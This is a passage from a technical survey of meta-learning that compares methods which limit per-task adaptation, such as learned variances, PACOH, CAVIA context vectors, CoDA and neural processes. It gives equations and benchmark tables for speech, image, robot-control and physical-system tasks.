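Chen and colleagues choose the variances that lead to the best predictions on query data. Maximising the joint probability of the weights and the training data would instead produce a learner that never adapts, because that probability grows without limit if every task keeps the shared weights and every variance shrinks to zero.

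Unlike a penalty, a small learned step size doesn't move the minimum of the loss. It only slows a layer's training, so the layer can still overfit after thousands of steps. This matters in text-to-speech, where a model may take thousands of steps to learn a new voice from a few minutes of recordings.

Chen and colleagues tested this with a reduced version of WaveNet, a network that generates audio. Their version had 123 layers and about three million weights. They meta-trained it with Reptile and learned variances, then adapted only the 12 layers with the largest variances, which hold 16% of the weights. Most of the adaptability was in the middle of the network, in layers that respond to 43 to 85 milliseconds of sound. Listeners rated the naturalness of the new voices from 1 to 5.

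| Method | 4 minutes of speech | 8 minutes of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, adapt a speaker code only | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| Ordinary pretraining, adapt all weights | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Reptile, adapt all weights | 1.93 | 2.09 |
| Reptile with learned variances, adapt 12 layers | 1.98 | 2.28 |

The same network trained on 40 hours of speech scored 2.59. With eight minutes of speech, adapting the 12 layers clearly beat adapting everything, but with four minutes the difference was within the margin of error. If less overfitting were the whole explanation, the advantage should have been larger with less data. Meta-training used eight-minute tasks, so the variances may have suited that amount best. The two Reptile methods were about equal in similarity to the target speaker.

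For images, Chen and colleagues used a hard version of Omniglot, with 20 characters per task, distorted images and 100 inner steps. With 15 images per character, learned variances raised accuracy from 72.8% to 73.6% for iMAML and from 77.8% to 78.9% for Reptile, but these gains were within the margins of error. The gains were significant with fewer images per character, as the theory predicts.

On this task, the learned variances were largest in the output layer, and adapting that layer alone worked about as well as adapting all the layers. The best layer to adapt on standard few-shot image tasks was the one before the output, much as in BOIL, and on sine waves it was the first layer.

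### A bound based on divergence from the prior

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a learner that outputs a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. The learner starts with a prior distribution and uses a task's data to turn it into a posterior. In meta-learning the prior itself comes from data, so there is a second level, with a distribution over possible priors before and after seeing the training tasks. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

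$$\mathrm{er}(\Pi) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\Pi) + \frac{1}{T\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\Pi}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_i\,\|\,\pi) + \left(\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{T\beta}\right) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi_0) + C.$$

- $\mathrm{er}(\Pi)$ is the expected error on new tasks, and $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\Pi)$ is the average error on the data of the $T$ training tasks after learning each one.
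- $\pi$ is a prior over functions, and $\rho_i$ is the posterior that the learner forms from $\pi$ and the $n$ examples of task $i$.
- $\Pi_0$ is the distribution over priors before any training, and $\Pi$ is the distribution that meta-learning produces.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(\rho/\pi)$ over functions drawn from $\rho$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.
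- $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants fixed in advance.
- $C$ covers the luck of the draw. For losses between 0 and 1 it is $\gamma/8T + \beta/8n + \ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt{T}$.

The number of parameters appears nowhere. The second term on the right measures how far the learner departs from the prior on each task, and the third does the same for the shared knowledge. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, write out the divergence for independent Gaussian weights. If a weight has prior mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and posterior mean $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma'^2$, it contributes

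$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2} + \frac{\sigma'^2 + (\mu'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right].$$

If the variance stays the same, the divergence reduces to the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, which is iMAML's penalty with $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. In the one-weight example, suppose the five measurements average 0.6 above the starting value. The estimate then moves by 0.2, its variance falls from 0.1 to 0.067, and the divergence is 0.24. Adding a million weights that kept their prior distributions would not change the divergence.

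The bound is loose for few-shot tasks. With 100 training tasks of five examples each, 95% confidence and the common choice $\beta = \sqrt{n}$ and $\gamma = \sqrt{T}$, $C$ alone is 0.37, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. Each unit of average per-task divergence adds another 0.45. Such bounds are more useful as training objectives than as predictions of accuracy.

Amit and Meir derived a related bound and trained networks on it, using handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the digit labels in one experiment and swapped some of the pixels in another. The learned prior gave the output layer the most freedom to change when labels were shuffled, and the early layers the most when pixels were swapped. New tasks had 2,000 examples, so this was not few-shot learning. With shuffled labels, the error on a new task was 0.75%, compared with 1.16% for MAML and 2.27% for learning from scratch.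 A prior learned from only one or two tasks was worse than none. Training on an older, looser bound gave an error of 83% because its complexity terms far outweighed the training error.

### PACOH's experiments

Minimising such a bound normally means optimising every task's posterior along with the prior. For any given prior, however, the posterior that minimises the bound has a known formula, so Rothfuss and colleagues use that formula and optimise only the prior. A good prior is then one whose functions already fit the training tasks well on average. PACOH keeps several such priors and pulls all of them towards a simple one.

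They compared PACOH with MAML and with a Bayesian neural network whose prior was an ordinary Gaussian centred on zero. The table gives root mean squared errors on new tasks.

| Tasks | Zero-centred prior | MAML | PACOH, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.195 |
| Calibration of an electron laser | 0.529 | 0.730 | 0.372 |
| Coma scores of intensive-care patients | 2.664 | 1.895 | 1.561 |
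| Red blood cell levels of the same group | 3.938 | 2.413 | 2.405 |
| Temperature sensors | 0.109 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

PACOH's learned prior beat the zero-centred one on all five datasets without reducing the number of weights, and its uncertainty estimates were also more accurate on all five. Its lead over MAML was large on two of the real datasets and negligible on the other two.

On Omniglot, Rothfuss and colleagues kept each alphabet intact, which left only 30 training tasks. PACOH reached 88.5% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks, compared with 79.5% for the zero-centred prior, which used no meta-learning, and 69.3% for MAML.

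Part of PACOH's advantage comes from restraining the shared parameters rather than the per-task learner. The most direct evidence comes from a version based on Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for fitting curves, because an earlier method learns the same kind of prior without the pull towards a simple one. On the laser data, PACOH had an error of 0.376, while the earlier method's error was 0.974, worse than the 0.876 for a Gaussian process with no meta-learning. On synthetic tasks, with fewer than 100 training tasks, the earlier method did much better on those tasks than on new ones, but this gap disappeared as tasks were added.

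The last experiment searched for peptides, short protein fragments, that bind strongly to a given immune-system molecule, a step in vaccine design. PACOH learned a prior from five variants of the molecule, then used it to choose which of more than 800 peptides to test on a sixth, the most genetically dissimilar. It chose nearly the best peptides within ten tests and still clearly outperformed the zero-centred prior after 50.

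## How do context vectors work, and how many numbers does a task need?

A context vector is a set of extra inputs to a network. Adapting to a task changes only these inputs and leaves the network's weights fixed. Finn and colleagues tried this in an appendix to the MAML paper, following a 2015 method by Marek Rei for adapting language models. They attached a vector of adjustable numbers to the network's input, or added it as extra channels if the input was an image. The outer loop learned a starting value for the vector along with the weights, and the inner loop changed only the vector.

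This worked on an easy problem, in which a point has to move to an unknown goal on a plane. After three steps of adaptation, the average return was −3.2, the same as MAML's. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, the context vector reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for MAML. It failed on the HalfCheetah direction task, where a simulated robot has to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. One step of adaptation raised MAML's return from −51 to 293, while the return with a context vector went from −40 to −44 and was still −43 after three steps. Finn and colleagues suggested that the outer loop had too little flexibility. Two years later, a differently trained context vector learned the same task, so the failure was not inherent to context vectors.

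### CAVIA's two updates

That method was CAVIA, short for "fast context adaptation via meta-learning". Its inner loop starts every task from a vector of zeros and changes nothing else:

$$\phi_i = 0 - \alpha \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{S_i}\big(f_\theta(\cdot, \phi)\big)\Big|_{\phi = 0}$$

Its outer loop changes only the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{Q_i}\big(f_\theta(\cdot, \phi_i)\big)$$

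The second gradient passes back through the inner step, as in MAML, because $\phi_i$ depends on $\theta$. The outer loop therefore trains the network both to use the context and to produce a gradient that improves it.

In a fully connected network, Zintgraf and colleagues concatenate $\phi$ to the input $x$, so that the first layer computes

$$W_x x + W_\phi \phi + b$$

before its nonlinearity. Within a task $\phi$ is the same for every input, so $W_\phi\phi$ is just a shift in the layer's biases. A learned starting value for $\phi$ would add nothing that the network lacks, since $b$ can absorb any constant shift.

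Starting from zero also makes the method less sensitive to the step size. One inner step shifts the biases by

$$-\alpha\, W_\phi W_\phi^\top \nabla_b \mathcal{L}_{S},$$

which is an ordinary gradient step on the biases multiplied by a learned matrix, much like LEO's step through its decoder. If the designer makes $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller, the outer loop can restore the same shift by making $W_\phi$ ten times larger. While $\phi$ is zero, $W_\phi$ has no effect on the output, so this rescaling doesn't disturb the network's predictions before adaptation. With a non-zero start it would. In MAML, the weights that the inner loop changes also compute the predictions, which makes such compensation harder.

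Zintgraf and colleagues tested this on sine waves with step sizes from 0.000001 to 10. CAVIA worked well over a much wider range than MAML, and a wider range than a version of CAVIA with a learned start. The trained networks compensated for smaller step sizes with larger gradients for $\phi$, which is consistent with the algebra.

Convolutional networks need another way to bring in the context. CAVIA uses feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which scales and shifts whole feature maps, the outputs of a convolutional layer's filters. Each map $h_i$ becomes

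$$\gamma_i h_i + \beta_i,$$

and one linear layer computes all the scales $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$ from $\phi$. The context can thus strengthen, suppress or offset a feature everywhere in the image. On miniImageNet, modulating the third of four convolutional layers worked best. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the early features are useful for any image task and so need no adjustment, which fits the freezing experiments on MAML.

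### Two numbers for a sine wave

Zintgraf and colleagues varied the length of the context vector in the sine test, using the usual small network and ten support points per wave. For a fair comparison, they gave MAML the same number of extra inputs, which its inner loop could change along with all the weights. The table shows mean squared errors, with margins of about 0.02, except for CAVIA with a one-number context vector, which has a margin of 0.06.

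| Extra inputs | CAVIA | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The paper gives amplitudes between 0.1 and 0.5, but the 0.5 must be a misprint for 5. If amplitudes only went up to 0.5, a network that always predicted zero would have an error of only about 0.05.

One number is too few, because varying it produces only a single curve through the two-dimensional family of waves. With two numbers, the error drops by three-quarters. Zintgraf and colleagues consider three ideal because phase is periodic, but two are enough in principle, because they can specify the amounts of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ in the wave. The small improvement from two to four is within the margins of error.

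Fifty context numbers do no harm even with only ten support points, which counts against a simple rule that fewer is better. The labels contain no noise, and the inner loop takes only a few steps from zero, along directions and at scales that the outer loop has chosen. We would expect serious overfitting if the inner loop instead fitted dozens of free parameters to ten noisy points by least squares. The first layer also has only 40 biases, so fifty context numbers cannot shift them in any way that forty could not. Zintgraf and colleagues advise making the vector long enough rather than as short as possible. They expect a very long one to overfit eventually, but never saw this happen.

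CAVIA's best error is 0.14 lower than plain MAML's, but giving MAML extra inputs narrows the gap to 0.04. CAVIA keeps this smaller advantage while adapting only a handful of numbers instead of more than 1,700. It was also more stable when the inner loop ran for longer at test time than in training.

### A larger shared network for images

On miniImageNet, Zintgraf and colleagues kept the context at 100 numbers and varied the number of filters in each convolutional layer. The table gives 5-way accuracies in per cent.

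| Method | Filters per layer | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32 | 48.1 | 63.2 |
| MAML | 64 | 44.7 | 61.9 |
| CAVIA | 32 | 47.2 | 59.1 |
| CAVIA | 128 | 49.8 | 64.6 |
| CAVIA | 512 | 51.8 | 65.9 |

At equal size, CAVIA does no better than MAML. With 32 filters, its 1-shot accuracy is 0.9 points lower, which is within the margin of error, but its 5-shot accuracy is lower by four points, a difference larger than the margin. The MAML scores in that row are for the version without second derivatives. Full MAML scored 48.7% on 1-shot tasks.

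CAVIA's advantage comes from being able to use a larger shared network. Widening the network at first also gives the per-task learner more freedom, because with 32 filters the 100 context numbers control only 64 scales and shifts. With 128 or more filters, all 100 numbers can have separate effects, so further widening doesn't increase the number of directions in which the per-task learner can move. Accuracy still rises by 2.0 points on 1-shot tasks and 1.2 points on 5-shot tasks between 128 and 512 filters, probably because the shared network is larger.

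MAML's fall from 48.1% to 44.7% is weaker evidence. Zintgraf and colleagues doubled the number of filters without changing any other setting, and the comparison between BOIL and MAML showed how much MAML's accuracy depends on its step size. The drop could therefore come from overfitting in the inner loop or from settings that no longer suited the larger network.

The largest CAVIA network lost about two points when the outer loop ignored second derivatives, while MAML lost only 0.6. The margins of error are too wide for a firm conclusion, but a larger loss for CAVIA would make sense. MAML's starting weights can be useful even if the outer loop doesn't account for how they affect the inner gradient, whereas CAVIA's context starts at zero and gets all its information about a task through that gradient.

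### Running robots

In reinforcement learning, CAVIA adapted 50 context numbers for the HalfCheetah robot, while MAML adapted more than 10,000 weights. After one inner step, CAVIA achieved higher returns than MAML both when the robot had to run in an unknown direction and when it had to run at an unknown speed. On the speed task, MAML had caught up after three steps.

Finn and colleagues' context vector had failed on the direction task. Their method learned a starting value for the vector, whereas CAVIA started it at zero. CAVIA also used a step size of 10, compared with 0.1 for MAML in these experiments. Zintgraf and colleagues did not test these two differences separately on the robot, but the sine experiments suggest that both matter. The direction task is also easier than it looks, because the learner only has to choose between two directions. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that some standard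 benchmarks need very little adaptation.

Results on a more practical control problem are less encouraging. In *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026), CAVIA is one of the methods used to adapt a controller to an unseen building. Its performance was stable but improved little over the adaptation episodes.

### Inferring the context with an encoder

An alternative to gradient steps is to train a second network, an encoder, that reads the support set and outputs the context. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple version. An encoder $h$ turns each example into a vector, the method averages these vectors, and a decoder $g$ uses the average to make predictions:

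$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i), \qquad \hat{y} = g(x, r)$$

The average has the same length however many examples there are, and it doesn't depend on their order. *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to image classification in a method called CNAPs. An adaptation network takes the task's whole dataset as input and adjusts the parameters of a classifier.

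An encoder needs no gradients for a new task, and training it requires no second derivatives. But it adds another network to train, and a single pass may not extract everything the examples contain. The methods can be compared on image completion, where each task is a photograph of a face and the learner has to predict the colour at every position from a limited set of known pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues gave CAVIA a context of 128 numbers, the same length as the neural process's vector, and a main network like the neural process's decoder. CAVIA and MAML each took five gradient steps. The table gives the mean squared error over the whole image when the known pixels are scattered at random or run in order from the top left corner.

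| Known pixels | CAVIA | MAML | Conditional neural process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, random | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 10, in order | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 100, random | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 100, in order | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 1,000, random | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 1,000, in order | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

With 10 or 100 pixels, the three methods have similar errors. With 1,000, the neural process's error is 1.5 times CAVIA's for random pixels and 3.5 times for ordered ones. The encoder seems to underfit when many pixels are known. It computes its vector once, without correcting any mismatch between the result and the known pixels, whereas each gradient step is computed to reduce that mismatch. The neural-process scores come from the original paper, so differences in training may also contribute to the gap.

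The table only weakly supports limiting what is learned per task. MAML adapts the entire network and is never more than 0.003 behind CAVIA, even with ten pixels, where overfitting should be worst.

An encoder can still be the better choice when adaptation must be fast. The robot controller in *CoRMA* (2026) must adapt while assembling parts, so its encoder continuously estimates the context from recent forces, movements and actions, without gradient steps. During training, the encoder learns to predict labels from a simulator that describe the contact between the parts. By contrast, learned prompts for CLIP and soft prompts for language models are extra inputs fitted by gradient descent while the pretrained weights stay fixed.

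### Two numbers for a physical system

Many physical systems obey the same equation with different constants, such as the strength of gravity for pendulums on Earth and Mars. The experimenter knows how many constants vary, so these systems are a good test of how long a context vector needs to be.

Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, developed a method called CoDA for this purpose. A network predicts how fast the state of a system is changing, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a trajectory. The weights for system $e$ are

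$$\theta^e = \theta^c + W\xi^e,$$

where $\theta^c$ and $W$ are shared and $\xi^e$ is a context of one or two numbers. Each context number moves all the weights together along one learned direction. By the definitions used so far, this is a latent code with a linear decoder. The border is thin, because concatenation and FiLM are special cases in which $W$ changes only the biases of the first layer, or only the scales and shifts. CoDA also penalises the size of $W$ and of $\xi^e$, which pulls the weights towards $\theta^c$ as a learned prior does.

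Training fits $\theta^c$, $W$ and the contexts of all the training systems together, without an inner loop. For a new system, gradient descent fits only its context, $\xi^e$. Kirchmeyer and colleagues preferred this to an encoder partly because earlier work had found that neural processes underfit.

Each method was given one trajectory from a new system, and its mean squared error was measured on 32 others. All methods used the same network for the dynamics. The CAVIA figures are for concatenation. Units differ from row to row.

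| System | Varying constants | MAML | ANIL | CAVIA | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey ($10^{-5}$) | 2 | 3,150 | 4,570 | 6.26 | 1.24 |
| Yeast metabolism ($10^{-4}$) | 2 | 1,081 | 1,688 | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| Reacting chemicals ($10^{-3}$) | 2 | 2.25 | 3.95 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Fluid flow ($10^{-4}$) | 1 | 51.1 | 48.6 | 26.0 | 9.65 |

MAML shows clear learner overfitting on the predator-prey systems. In the same units, its error was 60 on the training systems and 3,150 on new ones. When MAML had ten trajectories to learn from, its error on new systems fell to 173, while CoDA's fell only from 1.24 to 1.20. MAML and ANIL do far better on the chemical and fluid systems, where each trajectory contains much more data because it records the state at many points in space.

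ANIL adapts far fewer weights than MAML and still does worse on three of the four systems, so the position of the adaptable numbers evidently matters. Kirchmeyer and colleagues ran a more controlled test with CoDA. They let the context change only the first layer, only the last layer or all layers, and measured the error on new trajectories from the training systems. For predators and prey, the error was 1.27 with the last layer, 2.41 with the first and 1.52 with all layers. For yeast, it was 28.4 with the last layer, 2.12 with the first and 2.45 with all layers. Adjusting the final sum of features is enough for predators and prey because those equations are linear in the constants that vary. It is not enough for yeast, whose equations are nonlinear in those constants.

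Kirchmeyer and colleagues also varied the length of the context and found that the error was lowest when the length equalled the number of varying constants. Two numbers were best for the predator–prey and yeast systems, and four were best when four of the predator–prey constants varied. A shorter context clearly raised the error, and a longer one raised it slightly. This test, too, used the training systems, so it may understate how much a longer context raises the error on a new system with one trajectory.

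For equations that are linear in their constants, the match follows from the same arithmetic as for MAML's sums of sine waves. At any set of states, the gradients for different systems differ in at most as many directions as there are varying constants.

### A thousand numbers for the same system

Other methods use far longer contexts and do about as well. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin, 2024) uses a context of 1,024 numbers for the predator–prey systems, in which two constants vary. One small network processes the state, another processes the context, and a third combines their outputs. For a new system, the method changes only the context, which starts at zero.

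Their limit on the learner lies in the training. To predict a trajectory of system $e$, the method does not simply insert the context $\xi^e$. It takes the network's output at the context $\xi^j$ of another system and extrapolates to $\xi^e$ with a Taylor expansion, to first order

$$f(x, \xi^j) + \nabla_\xi f(x, \xi^j)\,(\xi^e - \xi^j).$$

The prediction is accurate only if the output varies smoothly with the context and the contexts stay close together. A penalty on the size of the contexts also helps keep them close.

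The table gives mean squared errors on new systems after adaptation to one trajectory. Within each row, the networks have about the same number of shared parameters. The Neural Context Flow uses a second-order expansion.

| System | Its context length | CAVIA | CoDA | Neural Context Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey ($10^{-5}$) | 1,024 | 120 | 2.19 | 1.99 |
| Yeast metabolism ($10^{-4}$) | 256 | 463 | 4.22 | 2.83 |
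| Sel'kov model of yeast ($10^{-3}$) | 256 | 859 | 8.28 | 2.03 |
| Brusselator reaction ($10^{-1}$) | 256 | 22.6 | 19.5 | 3.77 |
| Reacting chemicals ($10^{-3}$) | 256 | 68.0 | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| Fluid flow ($10^{-3}$) | 202 | 126 | 7.08 | 2.79 |

On the predator-prey system, the difference between CoDA and the Neural Context Flow is well within the variation between runs. A context of 1,024 numbers does not overfit one trajectory there, because training leaves it little freedom to do so. Context length does not explain the larger gaps either. On the Sel'kov model, the full Neural Context Flow had an error of 2.03, while a version with a first-order expansion and simpler training had an error of 677, though both used 256 numbers. Changing one constant in this model can switch it between steady and oscillating behaviour, which a straight-line extrapolation between contexts describes badly.

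CAVIA's poor results in this table are weak evidence about short or long contexts. On the four systems that both papers use, its errors here are 19 to 196 times those that Kirchmeyer and colleagues measured with concatenation, although Nzoyem and colleagues followed the same guidelines for generating the data. CoDA's errors are at most about seven times those that Kirchmeyer and colleagues measured for it. Nzoyem and colleagues say that CAVIA tends to overfit the few examples. But for five of the six systems, its error was about as high on the versions used for training as on new ones, so it may have trained badly instead.

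In a pendulum experiment, the benefit of context vectors depended on the amount of data. Nzoyem and colleagues trained on 25 strengths of gravity with four trajectories each, then adapted to two new strengths from one trajectory each. The error was 0.00004 for the Neural Context Flow, 0.46 for a separate network trained from scratch on that trajectory, and 115 for a single network without context. When they increased the number of trajectories per training system from one to twelve and tested on those same systems, the separate networks gradually stopped overfitting and ended with the lowest error.

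### What the numbers represent

Each pendulum context contained 256 numbers, although only gravity varied between pendulums. Nzoyem and colleagues plotted the first two numbers and found that pendulums with similar gravity had similar contexts. The context for a new pendulum with gravity of 14.75 was close to that of a training pendulum with gravity of 14.83. A long context can therefore behave like a much shorter one, which helps explain why its length matters so little.

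When a context is short, its numbers can correspond almost exactly to what varies between tasks. CoDA's two context numbers for predator-prey systems are close to a linear function of the two constants that vary between the systems. Kirchmeyer and colleagues worked out this function from nine training systems whose constants they knew, then used it to estimate the constants of 2,601 other systems. The estimates were off by 0.59% on average, and by 0.15% for systems whose constants lay between those of the training systems. When CAVIA had two context numbers for moving to a goal on a plane, one came to encode the goal's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, although CAVIA was not explicitly trained to separate them.

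*Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) extends CAVIA to several context vectors, one for each factor that varies between tasks, such as the amplitude and the phase of a sine wave. When only one factor changes, the inner loop updates only that factor's vector. This requires the designer to know which factor has changed, whereas CAVIA and CoDA need only the data.

Two other recent methods also fit a vector but use it differently. In *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (2025), a short vector modulates the weights of models whose form respects physical laws such as the conservation of energy. This method did better than the baselines on three systems that conserve energy and one that loses it. *Learning PDE solution operators with variable initial conditions via Latent Dynamics Networks* (2026) uses CAVIA's scheme for systems that follow the same partial differential equation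 from different starting conditions. Its context vector is the starting point of a simulation in a compressed space. The inner loop sets this vector to zeros and fits it to a short opening stretch of the data, and the fixed network then predicts the whole trajectory.

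## When does a small per-task learner do worse?

The context vectors in the previous section worked because the networks used the support set and because their shared weights could already express the new tasks. A small per-task learner can do badly when either condition fails.

### Ignoring the support set

Limiting the per-task learner does not prevent memorisation overfitting. Yin and colleagues measured its effect on the rotated-object tasks described in the first section. They rendered 100 greyscale images of each of 65 objects, trained on 50 objects and tested on the other 15. Each task had 15 support and 15 query images. Angles ran from 0 to 10, so one unit is 36°. Always guessing 5 gives a mean squared error of about 8.3.

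A conditional neural process did no better than guessing on new objects, even though its decoder received only 200 numbers about the support set. Its error was 8.48, compared with 5.39 for MAML.

Yin and colleagues' remedy limits the shared weights instead. They take the layers that encode the images before any adaptation, and replace each weight there with a Gaussian distribution whose mean and standard deviation the outer loop learns. Training then minimises

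$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}(f_{\theta,\phi_i})\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the encoder's weights, and $\phi_i$ is what the learner obtains from support set $S_i$: the adapted later layers in MAML, or the 200 numbers in the neural process. The second term penalises precise weights. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.6 to the penalty, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing but is pure noise. Storing 50 zero positions should take more information than learning to read a zero position from the support set, so a suitable $\beta$ favours adaptation.

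With this penalty, the error fell to 2.89 for the neural process and 2.26 for MAML. The result depended heavily on which weights were penalised. A similar penalty on *all* the neural process's weights, including those that process the support labels, gave an error of 7.73, and ordinary weight decay on all of them gave 6.86.

A sine-wave test shows the mechanism more directly. Each input included a code for the wave's amplitude, which let the network identify the training tasks. At test time the code was random, so a network that relied on it failed. The penalty drove the weights on the code close to zero, and the neural process's error fell from about 0.9 to 0.1.

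The penalty also worked for classification with fixed labels. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, it raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8%, barely above guessing, to 83.3%. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, it raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, though a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 41.1%.

Yin and colleagues justify the penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound, but the bound is too loose to explain these results. With 50 tasks, 15 query examples per task and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the worst possible error once the divergence passes about 2.2, and the single precise weight above adds more than that by itself.

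### Adding random offsets to the labels

Rajendran and colleagues prevent memorisation by changing the tasks. For each task they draw a random offset $\varepsilon$ and add it to every label in both the support set and the query set. As with shuffled class labels, the same photograph then has different correct answers in different tasks, so the learner needs the support set. If an image and its new label $Y'$ together determine the offset and the old label $Y$, then

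$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\varepsilon),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label given the image. With four equally likely offsets, the learner has to extract at least two bits from each support set. The offsets also turn each task into several, which helps against learner overfitting.

Rajendran and colleagues repeated the rotation test with and without offsets. In the table of mean squared errors below, "random weights" means the encoder's weights are Gaussian, as in Yin and colleagues' method.

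| Method | Original labels | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| MAML with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML, random weights, no penalty | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| MAML, random weights and penalty | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| Neural process | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| Neural process with penalty | 2.89 | 2.51 |

Much of the apparent benefit of the penalty for MAML came from other changes. Removing weight decay cut the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and the version with random weights but no penalty reached 2.80. Adding the penalty lowered the error only to 2.41, a smaller drop than the 0.73 spread between runs without the penalty. But it made the results much more consistent, reducing that spread to 0.04.

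For the neural process, random offsets worked better than the penalty, and combining the two did not improve results further. MAML's best result with offsets came without the penalty, although Rajendran and colleagues describe the two remedies as complementary. Even that result, 1.61, corresponds to a typical error of about 46°.

Fifty training objects may be too few. *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?* (Gao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test and also built a larger one with 1,350 training objects. On the original objects, the penalty again lowered the neural process's error, from 5.28 to 2.96, but MAML's error rose from 1.69 to 1.90. The ranking reversed on the larger set, where MAML was off by 25.3° on average and a neural process that gave more weight to support images resembling the query was off by 8.2°. With a fifth of the training objects, that neural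 process's error rose to 18.6°.

The larger experiment suggests that the neural process's earlier failure was due more to a shortage of training tasks than to its small per-task learner. MAML's figure is less certain because Gao and colleagues repeated the runs for the other methods but not for MAML, which they found sensitive to its settings. They also found that, with random offsets and altered images, adding the information penalty raised the neural process's error from 5.8° to 8.3°.

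Limiting the inner loop can help against memorisation. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) prunes the network in the inner loop during training to disrupt memorised answers. A narrow context vector, by contrast, limits what the network receives from the support set but leaves the memorised answers intact.

### Tasks that the shared weights cannot express

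Freezing most of a network relies on its features suiting the new task. Suppose a learner has the fixed features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ and adapts only their two coefficients, which is enough to fit the usual sine waves. If the new task is $\sin 2x$, on the usual range from −5 to 5, the best two coefficients account for only about 5% of the wave's mean square. More examples cannot reduce the remaining error. CAVIA with one context number had a similar problem even on the usual sine waves.

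Image studies often test this by training on miniImageNet and adapting to BSCD-FSL, a benchmark of crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The crop and satellite images share more visual features with the training photographs than the medical images do. Yunhui Guo and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2020. In their tests, which used 5 to 50 examples per class, ordinary pretraining followed by simple fine-tuning beat all the meta-learning methods they tried, on average.

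However, changing more weights does not always help when the domain gap is large. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) tested FRN, which classifies a query image by how well each class's support features can reconstruct the query's features. Fine-tuning FRN on the target domain lowered its accuracy, especially where the domain gap was large. The paper attributes the drop to FRN's features, which easily overfit a few examples.

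These results are compatible because a domain gap makes frozen features less suitable, but the learner still needs enough examples to find better ones. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* reports 1-shot and 5-shot results, whereas Guo and colleagues went up to 50 examples per class. The two studies also used different classifiers and training methods, so the number of examples is only a likely explanation for the difference in results. In the control experiments by Sewell and colleagues, ordinary full fine-tuning likewise became the best method only once there were 25 demonstrations. BOIL also outperformed ANIL when moving from cars to birds, which shows that adapting features can help across domains.

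Researchers still use entirely frozen features on the BSCD-FSL benchmark. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) pretrains a ten-layer residual network on miniImageNet alone and freezes it. For a new task, the method refines its predictions for the query images jointly, without further training. The paper tests it on eight datasets, including the four in BSCD-FSL.

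A small per-task learner can handle milder shifts. When Gao and colleagues tested their neural process on object categories absent from training, its error rose only from 8.2° to 9.1°. The new objects looked different, but the learner still had to infer the same kind of information, such as which angle counts as zero. Neural processes also did better than a network pretrained on all the training tasks and then fine-tuned on each new one, particularly with few images. In a test that required finding a specified object beside a distractor, one neural process was well ahead of the fine-tuned network with 25 images.

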